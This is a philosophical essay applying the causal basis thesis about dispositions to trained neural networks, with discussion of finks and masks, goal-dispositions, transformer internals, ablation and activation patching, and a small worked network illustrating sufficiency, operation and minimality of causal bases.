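# The Causal Basis Thesis Applied to Trained Neural Networks

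## Dispositions, goals and trained networks

Dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, are properties that concern how a thing would respond to some trigger. According to the causal basis thesis, anything with a disposition also has a causal basis for it, a property that joins with the trigger to cause the response. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982) that this is true of every disposition. Trained neural networks also have dispositions, some of which resemble goals, but their basis is much less clear.

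In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers prompted a language model to navigate a grid of cells to a goal cell. They varied the size of the grid and the number of obstacles, and altered the layouts in controlled ways to test how far the navigation generalised. A network that does this reliably will change its path if someone moves the goal cell, and go around a wall if someone blocks the direct route. Some property of the network causes this behaviour, and the question is which one. There are many candidates, since even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, consists of 124 million numbers and a procedure for using them.

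### The fragile glass

A fragile glass can sit in a cupboard for fifty years and never break. Its fragility concerns what would happen if something hit it. Philosophers call the blow the stimulus and the breaking the manifestation. Since the manifestation may never occur, two objects can differ in their dispositions without ever behaving differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), this is why dispositions have seemed mysterious in a way that size and shape have not.

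The word "fragile" does not specify a stimulus or a manifestation, so it is hard to say whether twisting counts as well as striking, or whether a collapsing house of cards has "broken". The philosopher David Lewis therefore first turned the everyday word into an explicit disposition, such as the disposition to break in response to a blow, and then tried to say what it is to have that disposition. Goal words need the same treatment, so "It is trying to reach the cell" has to be restated as a claim about which prompts and which grids lead to which moves.

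The obvious way to take Lewis's second step is with the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed. In the version given in *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997), a thing has at time *t* the disposition to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* if it underwent *s* at *t*. This improves on an earlier rule of Rudolf Carnap's, which classified only things that someone had tested and so left out untested ones, such as sugar still in the bowl.

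Lewis thought the analysis was false because of a kind of case that C. B. Martin had discovered. An electro-fink is a device connected to a dead wire that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so according to the analysis it is live, even though it is actually dead. A device that works in reverse makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. That wire has the disposition, but the conditional is false. A fink is anything that adds or removes a disposition in this way when the stimulus arrives.

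Lewis's own example is a sorcerer who watches over one fragile glass, intending to make it tough the moment anything hits it. The glass is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so this glass is fragile too, even though it would not break if struck. He added that the spell need not work instantly, because breaking takes time and a change partway through can stop it, much as a circuit-breaker cuts off a current before it has flowed long enough to kill.

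A mask blocks the manifestation of a disposition without changing the disposition itself. The standard example is a glass in packing material, which seems as fragile as ever but would survive a blow. On Lewis's reformed analysis, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. This handles finks but does not obviously handle masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) offers a further amendment for that reason.

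Some philosophers reject the counterexamples. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck and has only the disposition to break when struck without packing. A thing's dispositions then vary with its surroundings, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's claim that duplicates share their dispositions. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead hold that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the fully specified situations in which the stimulus occurs. Nobody has a good general account of how to weigh or count such situations. The proposal is easy to apply to networks, though, because researchers already run a model on many prompts or grids and report how often it succeeds.

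Finks and masks have counterparts in machine learning. A filter that deletes a model's answer before anyone reads it is a mask, and the model is still disposed to give that answer. An operator who loaded a different model as soon as a certain prompt arrived would be a fink. So a network may fail a test for a goal and still have the goal, or pass because of something outside the network. Tests are still good evidence. Lewis kept the simple conditional as a rough generalization, since fragile things mostly do break when struck.

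### Goals as dispositions

The nearest philosophical model for a goal is desire, and the most widely held theory of desire is dispositional, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who desires an outcome is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if their beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, 2025) treats this version as a leading statement of the view. Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a similar account of belief, as a disposition to act as if something were the case. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences.

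The simple theory counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she has no desire to. On Michael Smith's version, a desire disposes people to do whatever they *believe* will bring about the desired outcome. This excludes her case but not that of Dennis Stampe's tennis player, who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, gets nervous, and serves that way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau answer such cases by treating desire as a state whose function is to produce action. Other theorists explain desire in terms of pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or reward-based learning instead of action. Lauren Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the metaphysical assumptions behind the objections.

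A search for causal bases does not require settling this dispute, because it needs only a goal-disposition, which is weaker than a desire. A goal-disposition is a disposition to act in ways that bring about a certain outcome across a range of circumstances. A thing can have one without consciousness and, on this definition, without beliefs. The range matters because a network that outputs "right" on every turn will reach a cell on the right-hand edge of many empty grids, but will fail if the cell is moved to the left. Evidence of a goal-disposition comes from circumstances that require different actions to reach the same outcome, so the disposition will usually be multi-track, with several kinds of stimulus and manifestation.

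Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the dispositional view to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had a goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all, and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have desires according to theories like Stalnaker's. That seems to be the right reading of the theories, but the goal in this case was a sentence in a text file, which the program fed to the model. The grid agent likewise gets its task from a prompt. In such cases the instruction is part of the stimulus, and the disposition to turn such instructions into steering needs a basis in the network. If training instils a goal that appears without any instruction, the network must also contain whatever picks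 out the outcome.

Nor can researchers read the outcome off the training procedure. A system that learns from rewards may not take the reward function as its own goal, as *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out. They have to look at what the network does, and there are attempts to put a number on it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance on a task with what it could achieve by using its capabilities in full. Written as a fraction, the measure is

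$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R$ is the score on the task, $\pi$ is the system under test, $\pi_0$ is a baseline that makes no use of the capabilities, and $\pi^*_c$ is a system that makes full use of them. If the baseline scores 20, full use would score 80, and the system scores 65, then GD is 45/60, or 0.75. A clumsy system that does its best can score 1.

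Two networks could get the same score and work quite differently inside, so the measure describes the disposition's manifestation but doesn't identify its causal basis. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that neither behavioural tests nor searches of a model's internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious worry about the word "goal", but it has less force against a goal-disposition whose stimuli and manifestations are specified, because whether a network responds to particular grids with particular moves depends much less on the observer.

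### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part I* (Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 splitting "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each of its vectors has 768 numbers.

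Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head scores every token up to the current one for relevance and draws information from those with high scores, so the vector for "it" can come to contain information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP is a block of artificial neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately.

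Both kinds of component add their output to the vector they read from. The running total at each position is the residual stream. For layer $l$,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $x_l$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ adds, and $m_l$ is what the MLP layer adds after reading the heads' contribution. *Weight Patching* (2026) breaks the sum down further and treats each single MLP neuron as a unit with its own addition. Later layers read the total, so a component early in the stack can affect everything after it.

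After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again. A move in the grid world consists of one or more tokens produced this way.

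The weights are the numbers that determine what every attention head and MLP layer does to its input. Training adjusts them step by step, mostly to make the network better at predicting the next token, and afterwards they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the temporary values the network computes for each prompt, including the vectors in the residual stream. A disposition such as a glass's fragility is present before anything triggers it, and only the weights are present before the prompt arrives.

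### Ablation and activation patching

In the grid-world study, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate models that predict facts from a network's activations. The probes recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and planned sequences of moves. These results are suggestive, but a probe can find information that the network never uses, so finding causes requires an intervention. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough apparatus could work out the word from the ripples, but the word would still play no role in how the pond behaves.

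Ablation is the simplest intervention. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, lets the rest of the network run, and looks for a change in behaviour, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplied each component's output by a gate, set to 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it, and left the weights unchanged. Because the gate acts before the output enters the residual stream, removing a component's output also removes it from the input to every later layer. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) instead substituted the component's average value, which removes what is specific to the input and keeps the typical background. If the grid agent stops heading for the goal cell after an ablation, its steering depended on that component. If the agent still heads there, this is weaker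 evidence that its steering did not depend on the component, since other components may have preserved the behaviour.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with capital cities. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". In a third run, again on the Germany prompt, the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the stored one from the France run. If "Paris" becomes more probable, that component carries information that helps produce the answer. For the grid agent, the two inputs could be grids that differ only in the location of the goal cell, and a successful patch would send the agent toward the wrong cell. Testing every component requires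 a separate run for each, which takes a lot of compute in large models.

Ablation and patching can locate the important parts of a network in different places. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies both to a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Across layers, ablating attention head 2 had the largest effect in layer 0, while patching it had the largest effect in layer 6. Head 0 in layer 0 focused its attention just as narrowly as head 2 in that layer, but removing it made almost no difference. The two methods may give different results because ablation measures how much the behaviour depends on a component being present, whereas patching, as *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes it, tests what a route carries while leaving the route in place.

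*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that activation patching supports definitive causal claims. This is fair when the claim is that one component makes a difference on one pair of prompts. A causal basis must meet a higher standard, because together with the stimulus it must be sufficient for the manifestation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions that all the other components keep running during a patch, so a recovered behaviour does not prove that the patched heads form a sufficient subnetwork. For example, a patched head may supply "France" while many other components turn it into "Paris".

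That is compatible with four views of what makes the grid agent steer. The causal basis may be the whole set of trained weights. It may be a localized circuit, meaning a small subset of heads, neurons and connections that carries out the steering. It may be a pattern spread across the weights and not contained in any small group of components. Or there may be no single basis, because what looks like one goal is a collection of narrower dispositions, each with its own basis.

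## The argument that every disposition has a causal basis

All four views assume that the grid agent's steering has at least one causal basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that every possible disposition has a causal basis, which would justify this assumption. But their argument has gaps, and philosophers still dispute whether its conclusion holds without exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they widely agree that at least some dispositions have a causal basis distinct from themselves.

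### What a causal basis is

When something strikes a fragile glass, the glass warps and the strain breaks some of its molecular bonds. Those breaks start a chain reaction that shatters the glass. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) identifies the glass's type of molecular bonding as the causal basis of its fragility.

*Three theses about dispositions* defines a causal basis more exactly. For a surefire disposition, which always manifests given the stimulus, the causal basis is the property, or complex of properties, that together with the stimulus is a "causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. For a probabilistic disposition, which manifests only with some chance, the basis and the stimulus must be causally sufficient for that chance. If a certain blow gives a glass a 70 per cent chance of breaking, the basis is whatever property combines with the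 blow to make the chance 70 per cent, and nothing has to determine in advance whether the glass breaks on a given occasion.

A condition is sufficient if, given the laws of nature, it guarantees the effect. It is operative if it actually produces the effect. A condition can be sufficient without being operative. If a hammer shatters a glass just before a bullet reaches it, the bullet's flight is sufficient for the glass to end up broken, but the hammer blow is the operative condition.

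Prior, Pargetter and Jackson wrote of the causal basis that they had argued "only that it exists", and they did not claim that it must be categorical or intrinsic. A categorical property, such as being square, is one a thing has regardless of what it would do in other circumstances. An intrinsic property is one that does not depend on the thing's surroundings. *The Identity Theory* counts only categorical properties as bases, such as the polymer chains that make a rubber band elastic. Bauer, in *Four Theories of Pure Dispositions*, cites the 1982 paper as an example of the theory that every disposition needs a categorical basis, which is more than the paper's argument was meant to establish.

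The difference affects what could count as a basis in a network. Suppose someone describes an attention head as moving information about the goal cell to the position where the network chooses a move. This describes what the head would do given certain inputs, so the property described is itself a disposition. It can be a basis on the 1982 definition but not on the narrower ones. The narrower definitions may be too strict even for glass, because David Armstrong, who thought all properties were really categorical, remarked that talk of molecular bonding is again talk of dispositions.

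### The argument for deterministic worlds

The argument uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On this approach, "if someone knocked the glass, it would break" is true if the glass breaks in the closest world where someone knocks it, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world. McKitrick reconstructs the argument in nine steps, which go roughly like this:

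1. Suppose that the actual world is deterministic and contains a fragile glass, A.
2. If A is fragile, then in the closest world where someone knocks it, A breaks a moment later. Call this world *w*.
3. So if A does not break in *w*, A is not fragile.
4. *w* is also deterministic and has the same laws, because a change in the laws would be a gratuitous departure from actuality.
5. So if A is fragile, the past and the laws of *w* determine that A breaks.
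6. If they determine that an event happens, the event has a causally operative sufficient condition.
7. So A's breaking in *w* has a causally operative sufficient condition.
8. So A's breaking in *w* has a causal basis.
9. So if A is fragile and determinism is true, A's fragility has a causal basis.

The argument does not depend on what glass is made of, so if it works for A, it works for any surefire disposition in a deterministic world, including one that nobody has studied.

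Steps 2 and 3 assume the simple conditional analysis, which Martin challenged twelve years later with his examples of finks. The glass that Lewis's sorcerer protects does not break in *w*, so by step 3 it is not fragile, but Lewis counted it as fragile. Someone who agrees with Lewis that duplicates have the same dispositions can repair the argument by considering an unprotected duplicate of the glass. The duplicate would break, and if the basis of its fragility is intrinsic, the protected glass has that basis too. Unlike the original argument, the repaired one requires the basis to be intrinsic.

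### The extension to indeterministic worlds

The remaining worlds are all indeterministic, so Prior, Pargetter and Jackson reasoned that any counterexample must come from one of them. If they could rule out counterexamples there too, they would have shown that the thesis holds for all possible dispositions. They meant it to cover even the cases that *Three theses about dispositions* calls "irreducibly probabilistic", in which no hidden detail would turn the chance into a certainty.

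The second, probabilistic clause of the definition makes this possible. If the laws of nature don't determine whether a struck glass breaks, no property of the glass can guarantee that it does, and its disposition to break would have no basis if the definition required a guarantee. Under the second clause, the glass needs only a property that fixes its chance of breaking when struck. The clause will also matter for networks, because people often sample their outputs at random.

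McKitrick points out that the indeterministic worlds Prior, Pargetter and Jackson discuss seem to be ones where some events have probabilistic causes. Their argument does not cover worlds where some events have no causes at all.

### McKitrick's objections

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson describe determinism as the view that sufficiently similar repetitions must lead to the same result. In Lewis's version, no two worlds that always obey the actual laws can match up to some time and diverge afterwards. Neither version mentions causes. This omission is part of McKitrick's objection to step 6. There could be a world whose laws ensure that a shattering always follows a blow even though nothing causes the shattering, and step 6 would be false in that world.

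Step 6 requires a further premise, that every event has a cause. McKitrick does not think omitting it is especially damaging, because an argument that worked for every world where events have causes might be enough. That seems right for most purposes, since nobody who investigates a glass or a neural network seriously thinks its behaviour might be regular but uncaused.

She thinks the move from step 7 to step 8 is a bigger problem. Step 7 implies that something was sufficient for the breaking, but not that the glass supplied any of it. In an example from Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot hates styrofoam so much that he tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if struck, and its breaking would have a sufficient condition, but most of that condition would lie in the man. The dish contributes only the structure that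 makes the sound, which is hardly a basis for fragility.

Also, even if some property of A in *w* helps to cause the breaking, it does not follow that A has that property in the actual world. In *w* someone has just knocked the glass, and it may have acquired properties that the glass in the cupboard lacks.

Imagining a steel cup in place of the glass answers part of this. With the same surroundings and the same blow, the cup would survive, so those conditions were not enough by themselves to break the glass. Something about the glass also made a difference. This doesn't show that the glass had the relevant property before the blow, but for an ordinary glass there is independent evidence that it did, since its bonds were already there. The comparison also cannot show that the property is anything more than the fragility itself.

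### Dispositions with no further basis

Molière made fun of a doctor who said opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. A better explanation is that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which bind to receptors in the brain. A bare disposition is one that has no better explanation of this kind, because it has no causal basis distinct from itself.

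The causal basis thesis alone does not rule out bare dispositions, since a disposition that helped cause its own manifestation would count as its own basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson ruled this out by also arguing that no disposition is identical to its basis (the Distinctness Thesis). McKitrick rejects their arguments for this second thesis and defends the possibility of bare dispositions. She counts two properties as distinct only if having one does not entail having the other. Otherwise every disposition would trivially have a further basis because, for example, being a fragile glass is not quite the same property as being fragile.

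McKitrick's defence starts from a thought experiment. An object always responds in a certain way in certain circumstances. Investigators have an almost complete list of its properties and what each one causes, but none of them accounts for the response. McKitrick thinks it would still be natural to call the object disposed to respond that way. An opponent could insist that the word "disposition" does not apply without a further basis, but this would only be a dispute about the word, since the object would behave the same way whatever anyone called it.

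Physics may supply real examples of bare dispositions. George Molnar and Stephen Mumford argue from fundamental particles, which have properties such as charge and spin. Having a negative charge seems to consist in being disposed to repel some things and attract others. In experiments, these particles behave like points with no internal structure. If they have no parts, the properties of their parts cannot explain their dispositions, so these dispositions appear to be bare.

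Williams (2009), in *The ungrounded argument is unfounded*, replies that this conclusion doesn't follow. A particle without parts could still have a categorical property on which its charge depends. Physicists don't mention any such property, but Williams argues that this is because they learn about particles by bombarding them and recording how they react. They would therefore describe particles in terms of reactions whether or not there was anything else to describe. This reply weakens the argument for bare dispositions, but it doesn't identify a categorical property that an electron has. Williams relies on metaphysical reasons for thinking that there is one.

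Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar argue that bare dispositions are impossible. Imagine a soluble sugar cube sitting on a table, with no further property that explains its solubility. In one possible world, someone puts the cube in water and it dissolves. In another, someone puts it in water and it doesn't. If the cube is soluble, the first world must be closer to the actual world than the second. But by hypothesis, no other fact about the cube makes it closer. Smith and Stoljar conclude that a believer in bare dispositions must accept "bare similarity" between worlds, a similarity that nothing about the worlds themselves explains. They think this makes no sense, because whether two things are similar depends on what each of them is like.

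McKitrick has several replies. One is that the argument requires claims about dispositions to be equivalent, by definition, to claims about what would happen, and examples like the electro-fink give reason to doubt this. Another is to accept bare similarity. Worlds might be alike in their relations to other worlds, just as two people can be alike in living within a mile of Boston. She also argues that Smith and Stoljar's demand for an explanation in non-dispositional terms assumes what they set out to prove. This last reply seems the strongest, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that facts about what would happen must always rest on facts about what does happen.

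J. L. Mackie attacked the need for a basis with a different example, in which two glasses have exactly the same intrinsic features but only one would break if knocked. Joshua Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, defends the claim that every disposition of a physical object has an *intrinsic* basis, so the example threatens his claim more than it threatens the 1982 thesis. He replies that the breakable glass could break in virtue of an intrinsic feature that both glasses share, provided that there is a law of nature about that glass in particular. Such a law would be very strange, but the example is very strange too.

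In another of Mackie's cases, the glasses behave differently only because they were made by different methods, and the method directly affects whether a glass breaks, without leaving any trace in it. Hoffman answers that both glasses then have the same disposition, to break if struck *and* made by the first method, but only one meets the second condition. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could give a simpler answer. They did not require the basis to be intrinsic, so they could say that the first glass's history is part of its basis.

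Hauska (2008), in *In defence of causal bases*, argues that every disposition has a causal basis. He addresses the issue because Lewis's reformed analysis would fail for any disposition that lacked one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauska also criticizes Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's 1982 argument for the same conclusion. One can therefore reject their argument and still accept its conclusion.

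### Rival definitions

Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of a causal basis. The 1982 definition allows a basis to include an object's history and surroundings. One rival definition, drawn from Lewis's reformed analysis, excludes them because it identifies the basis with the intrinsic property that the analysis mentions.

That exclusion matters for dispositions that seem to depend on surroundings. Sydney Shoemaker's example is a key that can open his front door. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the key no longer opens the door, although the key has not changed. One response is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, and still has it. McKitrick thinks instead that some dispositions are extrinsic, since building a fortress around a vulnerable thing could make it invulnerable. Gabriele Contessa, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy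 lists among the critics of the 1982 definition, raises a further question in the title of his 2012 paper, *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* The lock may help determine whether the key has the disposition without being part of what the key contributes when it turns.

McKitrick defines a causal basis as any property of the disposed object that is causally efficacious for the manifestation. She regards this as close to the 1982 definition, which also allows a disposition to be its own basis. She adds that an object may have several bases for one disposition, because many of its properties could be efficacious. She also distinguishes the basis from what she calls the circumstances of manifestation, which include the blow to the glass and background conditions such as temperature and gravity. Without a distinction like this, a sufficient condition for the glass's breaking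 would have to include the gravity in the room.

Daniel Nolan objects to a different part of the 1982 definition. He thinks the link between a disposition's stimulus and its manifestation need not be causal. If he is right, some dispositions could have a stimulus and a manifestation but no causal basis in the 1982 sense, because no causation occurs when they manifest.

Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark (2024), in *What are the Causal Bases of Dispositions?*, say that nobody had systematically investigated the concept of a causal basis before. On their account, a causal basis is both a possible cause of the disposition's manifestations and a ground of the disposition, meaning that the thing has the disposition in virtue of having the basis. Like the 1982 definition, their account allows bases that are neither categorical nor intrinsic.

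The second role helps to separate a basis from the conditions in which it operates. A blow causes the glass to break, but the glass is not fragile in virtue of the blow. Similarly, the grid agent would make no moves without the electricity that powers its computer, so the electricity is among the causes of every move. But the agent does not seem to lose its disposition to steer when someone switches the computer off, just as a glass stays fragile in a room where nothing can strike it. If so, the electricity does not ground the disposition and is not part of its basis. The 1982 definition can give the same result only if the stimulus includes a computer that is switched on. Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark's account therefore seems better suited to networks, where much machinery contributes to each output.

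### Whether dispositions do any causing

The last of the three theses of 1982, the Impotence Thesis, is that dispositions do not cause their manifestations. It follows from the other two theses with one extra assumption. One thesis is that every disposition has a causal basis, which is sufficient, as far as the object's properties go, to explain the manifestation. The other is that the disposition is a different property from its basis. The extra assumption is that no event can have two operative sufficient conditions, so if the basis causes the manifestation, the disposition does not. Philosophers call this an exclusion argument, and some have used the same reasoning to deny that mental properties cause anything.

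The extra assumption is doubtful. Jonathan Schaffer points out that when a large rock breaks a window, each half of the rock may have been enough to break it. McKitrick gives the example of a scale that signals when a package weighs more than 20 pounds. A 21-pound package triggers the signal because it weighs 21 pounds, but also because it weighs more than 20, and there seems to be no reason to choose between the two. In a later paper, *Are dispositions causally relevant?* (2005), McKitrick argues that on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance, dispositions are relevant to their manifestations.

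If the Impotence Thesis were true, "the agent turned left because it had the goal of reaching the cell" would not name the cause of the turn. It could still be informative, since it would imply that some property of the agent caused such turns. Researchers would still search for that property as they do now.

### The case of a network on a computer

Most of these objections are weaker for a neural network than for an arbitrary object in an arbitrary possible world. To address the possibility of regularity without causation, for example, a researcher can change a stored weight, or an activation in the middle of a run, while keeping everything else the same. If the agent's moves change, and change back when the researcher restores the original value, then that value was among the causes of those moves on any ordinary view of causation. Philosophers can still question what causation is, but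 that doubt would apply to all of experimental science.

In ordinary use, a network also has the same weights in *w* as in the actual world, because a prompt does not alter them, whereas knocking a glass might change the glass. Researchers can also copy the weights and give the prompt to the copy instead. Copies also help answer Mackie's second case. A copy has never undergone training, yet if the same program runs it on the same hardware, it behaves like the original apart from any randomness in the sampling or the arithmetic. So training seems to affect behaviour only through its effect on the weights.

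McKitrick's worry about where the sufficient condition lies is harder to dismiss. A file of weights does nothing without a program that multiplies the numbers in the right order, a chip to run the program, and software that converts the chosen tokens into moves on the grid. Any of these could contribute to the steering. If the grid software corrected every move that led away from the goal cell, the agent would reach the goal reliably, but the software would be responsible, much as the man who hates styrofoam is responsible for the broken dish.

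Researchers can test for this by keeping the software and replacing the trained weights with random ones. If the agent still reaches the goal cell, the steering comes from somewhere else. If it wanders, something about the trained weights makes a difference, though perhaps only in combination with the rest of the system. Anyone who claims to have found a basis in the network therefore has to specify what counts as the network and what belongs to the conditions around it.

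The argument from fundamental particles does not apply to a network, because a network has parts and researchers can change them separately. But if the weights are simply numbers and the network is a formula that uses them, mathematics alone determines the score that each token receives after each prompt. Having those weights in that formula then entails having the disposition to produce those scores. By McKitrick's test for distinctness, the two properties are not distinct, and the disposition looks bare after all. Nolan's objection also applies, since the relation between a formula's input and output is mathematical and not causal.

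Both problems disappear if the basis is physical. A computer stores the weights as electrical states of its memory, and these states produce an output only because of the laws of physics and the way the machine works. Under different laws the same states might produce something else, so having them does not entail having the disposition. "The weights" is then a convenient name for a physical property that researchers can alter, and the link between the prompt and the output is causal.

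It is reasonable to accept that a network's goal-disposition has a causal basis even if the 1982 argument fails as a proof about all possible dispositions. This leaves open how large the basis is. Adding irrelevant properties to a sufficient condition leaves it sufficient, so a property complex that guarantees the steering may include many weights that have nothing to do with the steering. Only the requirement that the basis be causally operative can exclude those weights, and applying it requires experiments on the network's parts.

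## What a causal basis must do, shown on a small network

The 1982 definition requires a causal basis to be sufficient for the manifestation given the stimulus, to operate in producing the manifestation, and to be present in the object even if the stimulus never occurs. These three conditions can be checked by hand in a network with four weights, but they are hard to check in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million.

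### Two paths to one output

The network has an input $x$, two hidden units $a$ and $b$, and an output $G$. Each hidden unit applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad G = a + b$$

The stimulus is the input $x = 1$, and the behaviour, which could stand for the grid agent's turning left, occurs if $G$ reaches a threshold. All four weights equal 1. Two form path *a*, which runs from the input through unit $a$ to the output, and the other two form path *b*. Removing a path means setting its weights to 0.

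When $x = 1$, both units take the value 1, so $G = 2$. If the threshold is 1, either path is sufficient on its own, and the network is redundant. If the threshold is 2, only the pair is sufficient, and the network is joint. Path *a* has the same weights and carries the same signal in both networks, but it is sufficient only in the redundant one. So we can't tell whether a component is sufficient by examining it alone.

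The values of the two units help produce the output, but they can't be the basis, because the network has its weights but not these values before the input arrives. Weights that a fink adds when it detects that $x = 1$ are also absent before the input arrives, so they can't be the basis either, even though they would be sufficient and would operate.

### A backup that does nothing

Now let the threshold be 1 and change the second unit to

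$$b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a)$$

When $x = 1$, unit $a$ takes the value 1, unit $b$ takes the value 0, and $G = 1$. Removing path *a* makes unit $b$ rise to 1, so $G$ stays at 1. Path *b* is sufficient because it guarantees that $G$ reaches 1 even without path *a*, but it is a dormant backup that contributes nothing in the intact network. Only path *a* meets the condition about operating, because it alone produces $G = 1$ when both paths are present.

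The effects of removing paths from the three networks are as follows.

| Network | Threshold | $G$ when intact | $G$ without *a* | $G$ without *b* | $G$ without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who recorded only whether the behaviour occurred could not tell the redundant network from the backup network, because in both the behaviour survives the loss of either path and stops after the loss of both. But removing path *a* halves $G$ in the redundant network and leaves it unchanged in the backup network. In the intact run, unit $b$ has the value 1 in the redundant network and 0 in the backup network. Ablation can show that a path is sufficient, but a researcher also has to examine the intact network to find out whether the path operates. This matters in practice because researchers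 have found backup components in real language models.

The rival definitions treat the dormant path, *b*, differently. Path *b* is not a basis on the definition drawn from Lewis, because when $x = 1$ the intact network keeps path *b* but path *a* causes the behaviour. Ferreira Ruiz and Hundertmark require only a *possible* cause of manifestations, and path *b* is one because it would produce the behaviour in a damaged network. Whether path *b* is a basis on their account then depends on whether the intact network has its disposition in virtue of path *b*, which is hard to settle.

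Describing the disposition more exactly removes most of the difficulty. The network is disposed to produce the behaviour when $x = 1$, and path *a* is the basis of this disposition. It is also disposed to produce the behaviour when $x = 1$ *and path* a *is missing*. Path *b* is the basis of this second disposition, and it operates when the disposition manifests.

### Minimality

Suppose the redundant network gets a second input $y$, a unit $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and a second output $H = c$. The two new weights never affect $G$. But the set of all six weights is sufficient for the behaviour, the network has all six before the stimulus arrives, and the set produces the behaviour in the loose sense that some of its members do. The 1982 definition does not clearly exclude this set, because it doesn't require every part of a basis to operate.

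Many people would therefore add a fourth condition, that a basis be minimal. A basis is minimal if removing any part of it would make it insufficient. Path *c* can be removed without losing sufficiency, so it belongs to no minimal basis of this behaviour.

A causal basis should be minimal partly because an explanation should leave out what makes no difference. In McKitrick's example, a ball breaks a window. The ball's mass and velocity are relevant, but its colour and the fact that it belongs to little Johnny are not. Minimality also matters in practice, because anyone who wants to stop the behaviour without disturbing $H$ has to know that path *c* has nothing to do with the behaviour. Without minimality, "the whole network" would be a correct basis for every disposition the network has.

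In McKitrick's working account, a causally efficacious property must belong to a minimal sufficient set, which is a set that is sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature, and has no smaller part that is also sufficient. She allows that an effect may have several such sets, and she doubts that any of them is privileged. The redundant network has two, path *a* and path *b*. If ten paths each add 1 to $G$ and the threshold is 5, any five of them form a minimal basis. That network has 252 minimal bases, so it is a mistake to ask for *the* minimal basis. A researcher would have to remove six paths to stop the behaviour.

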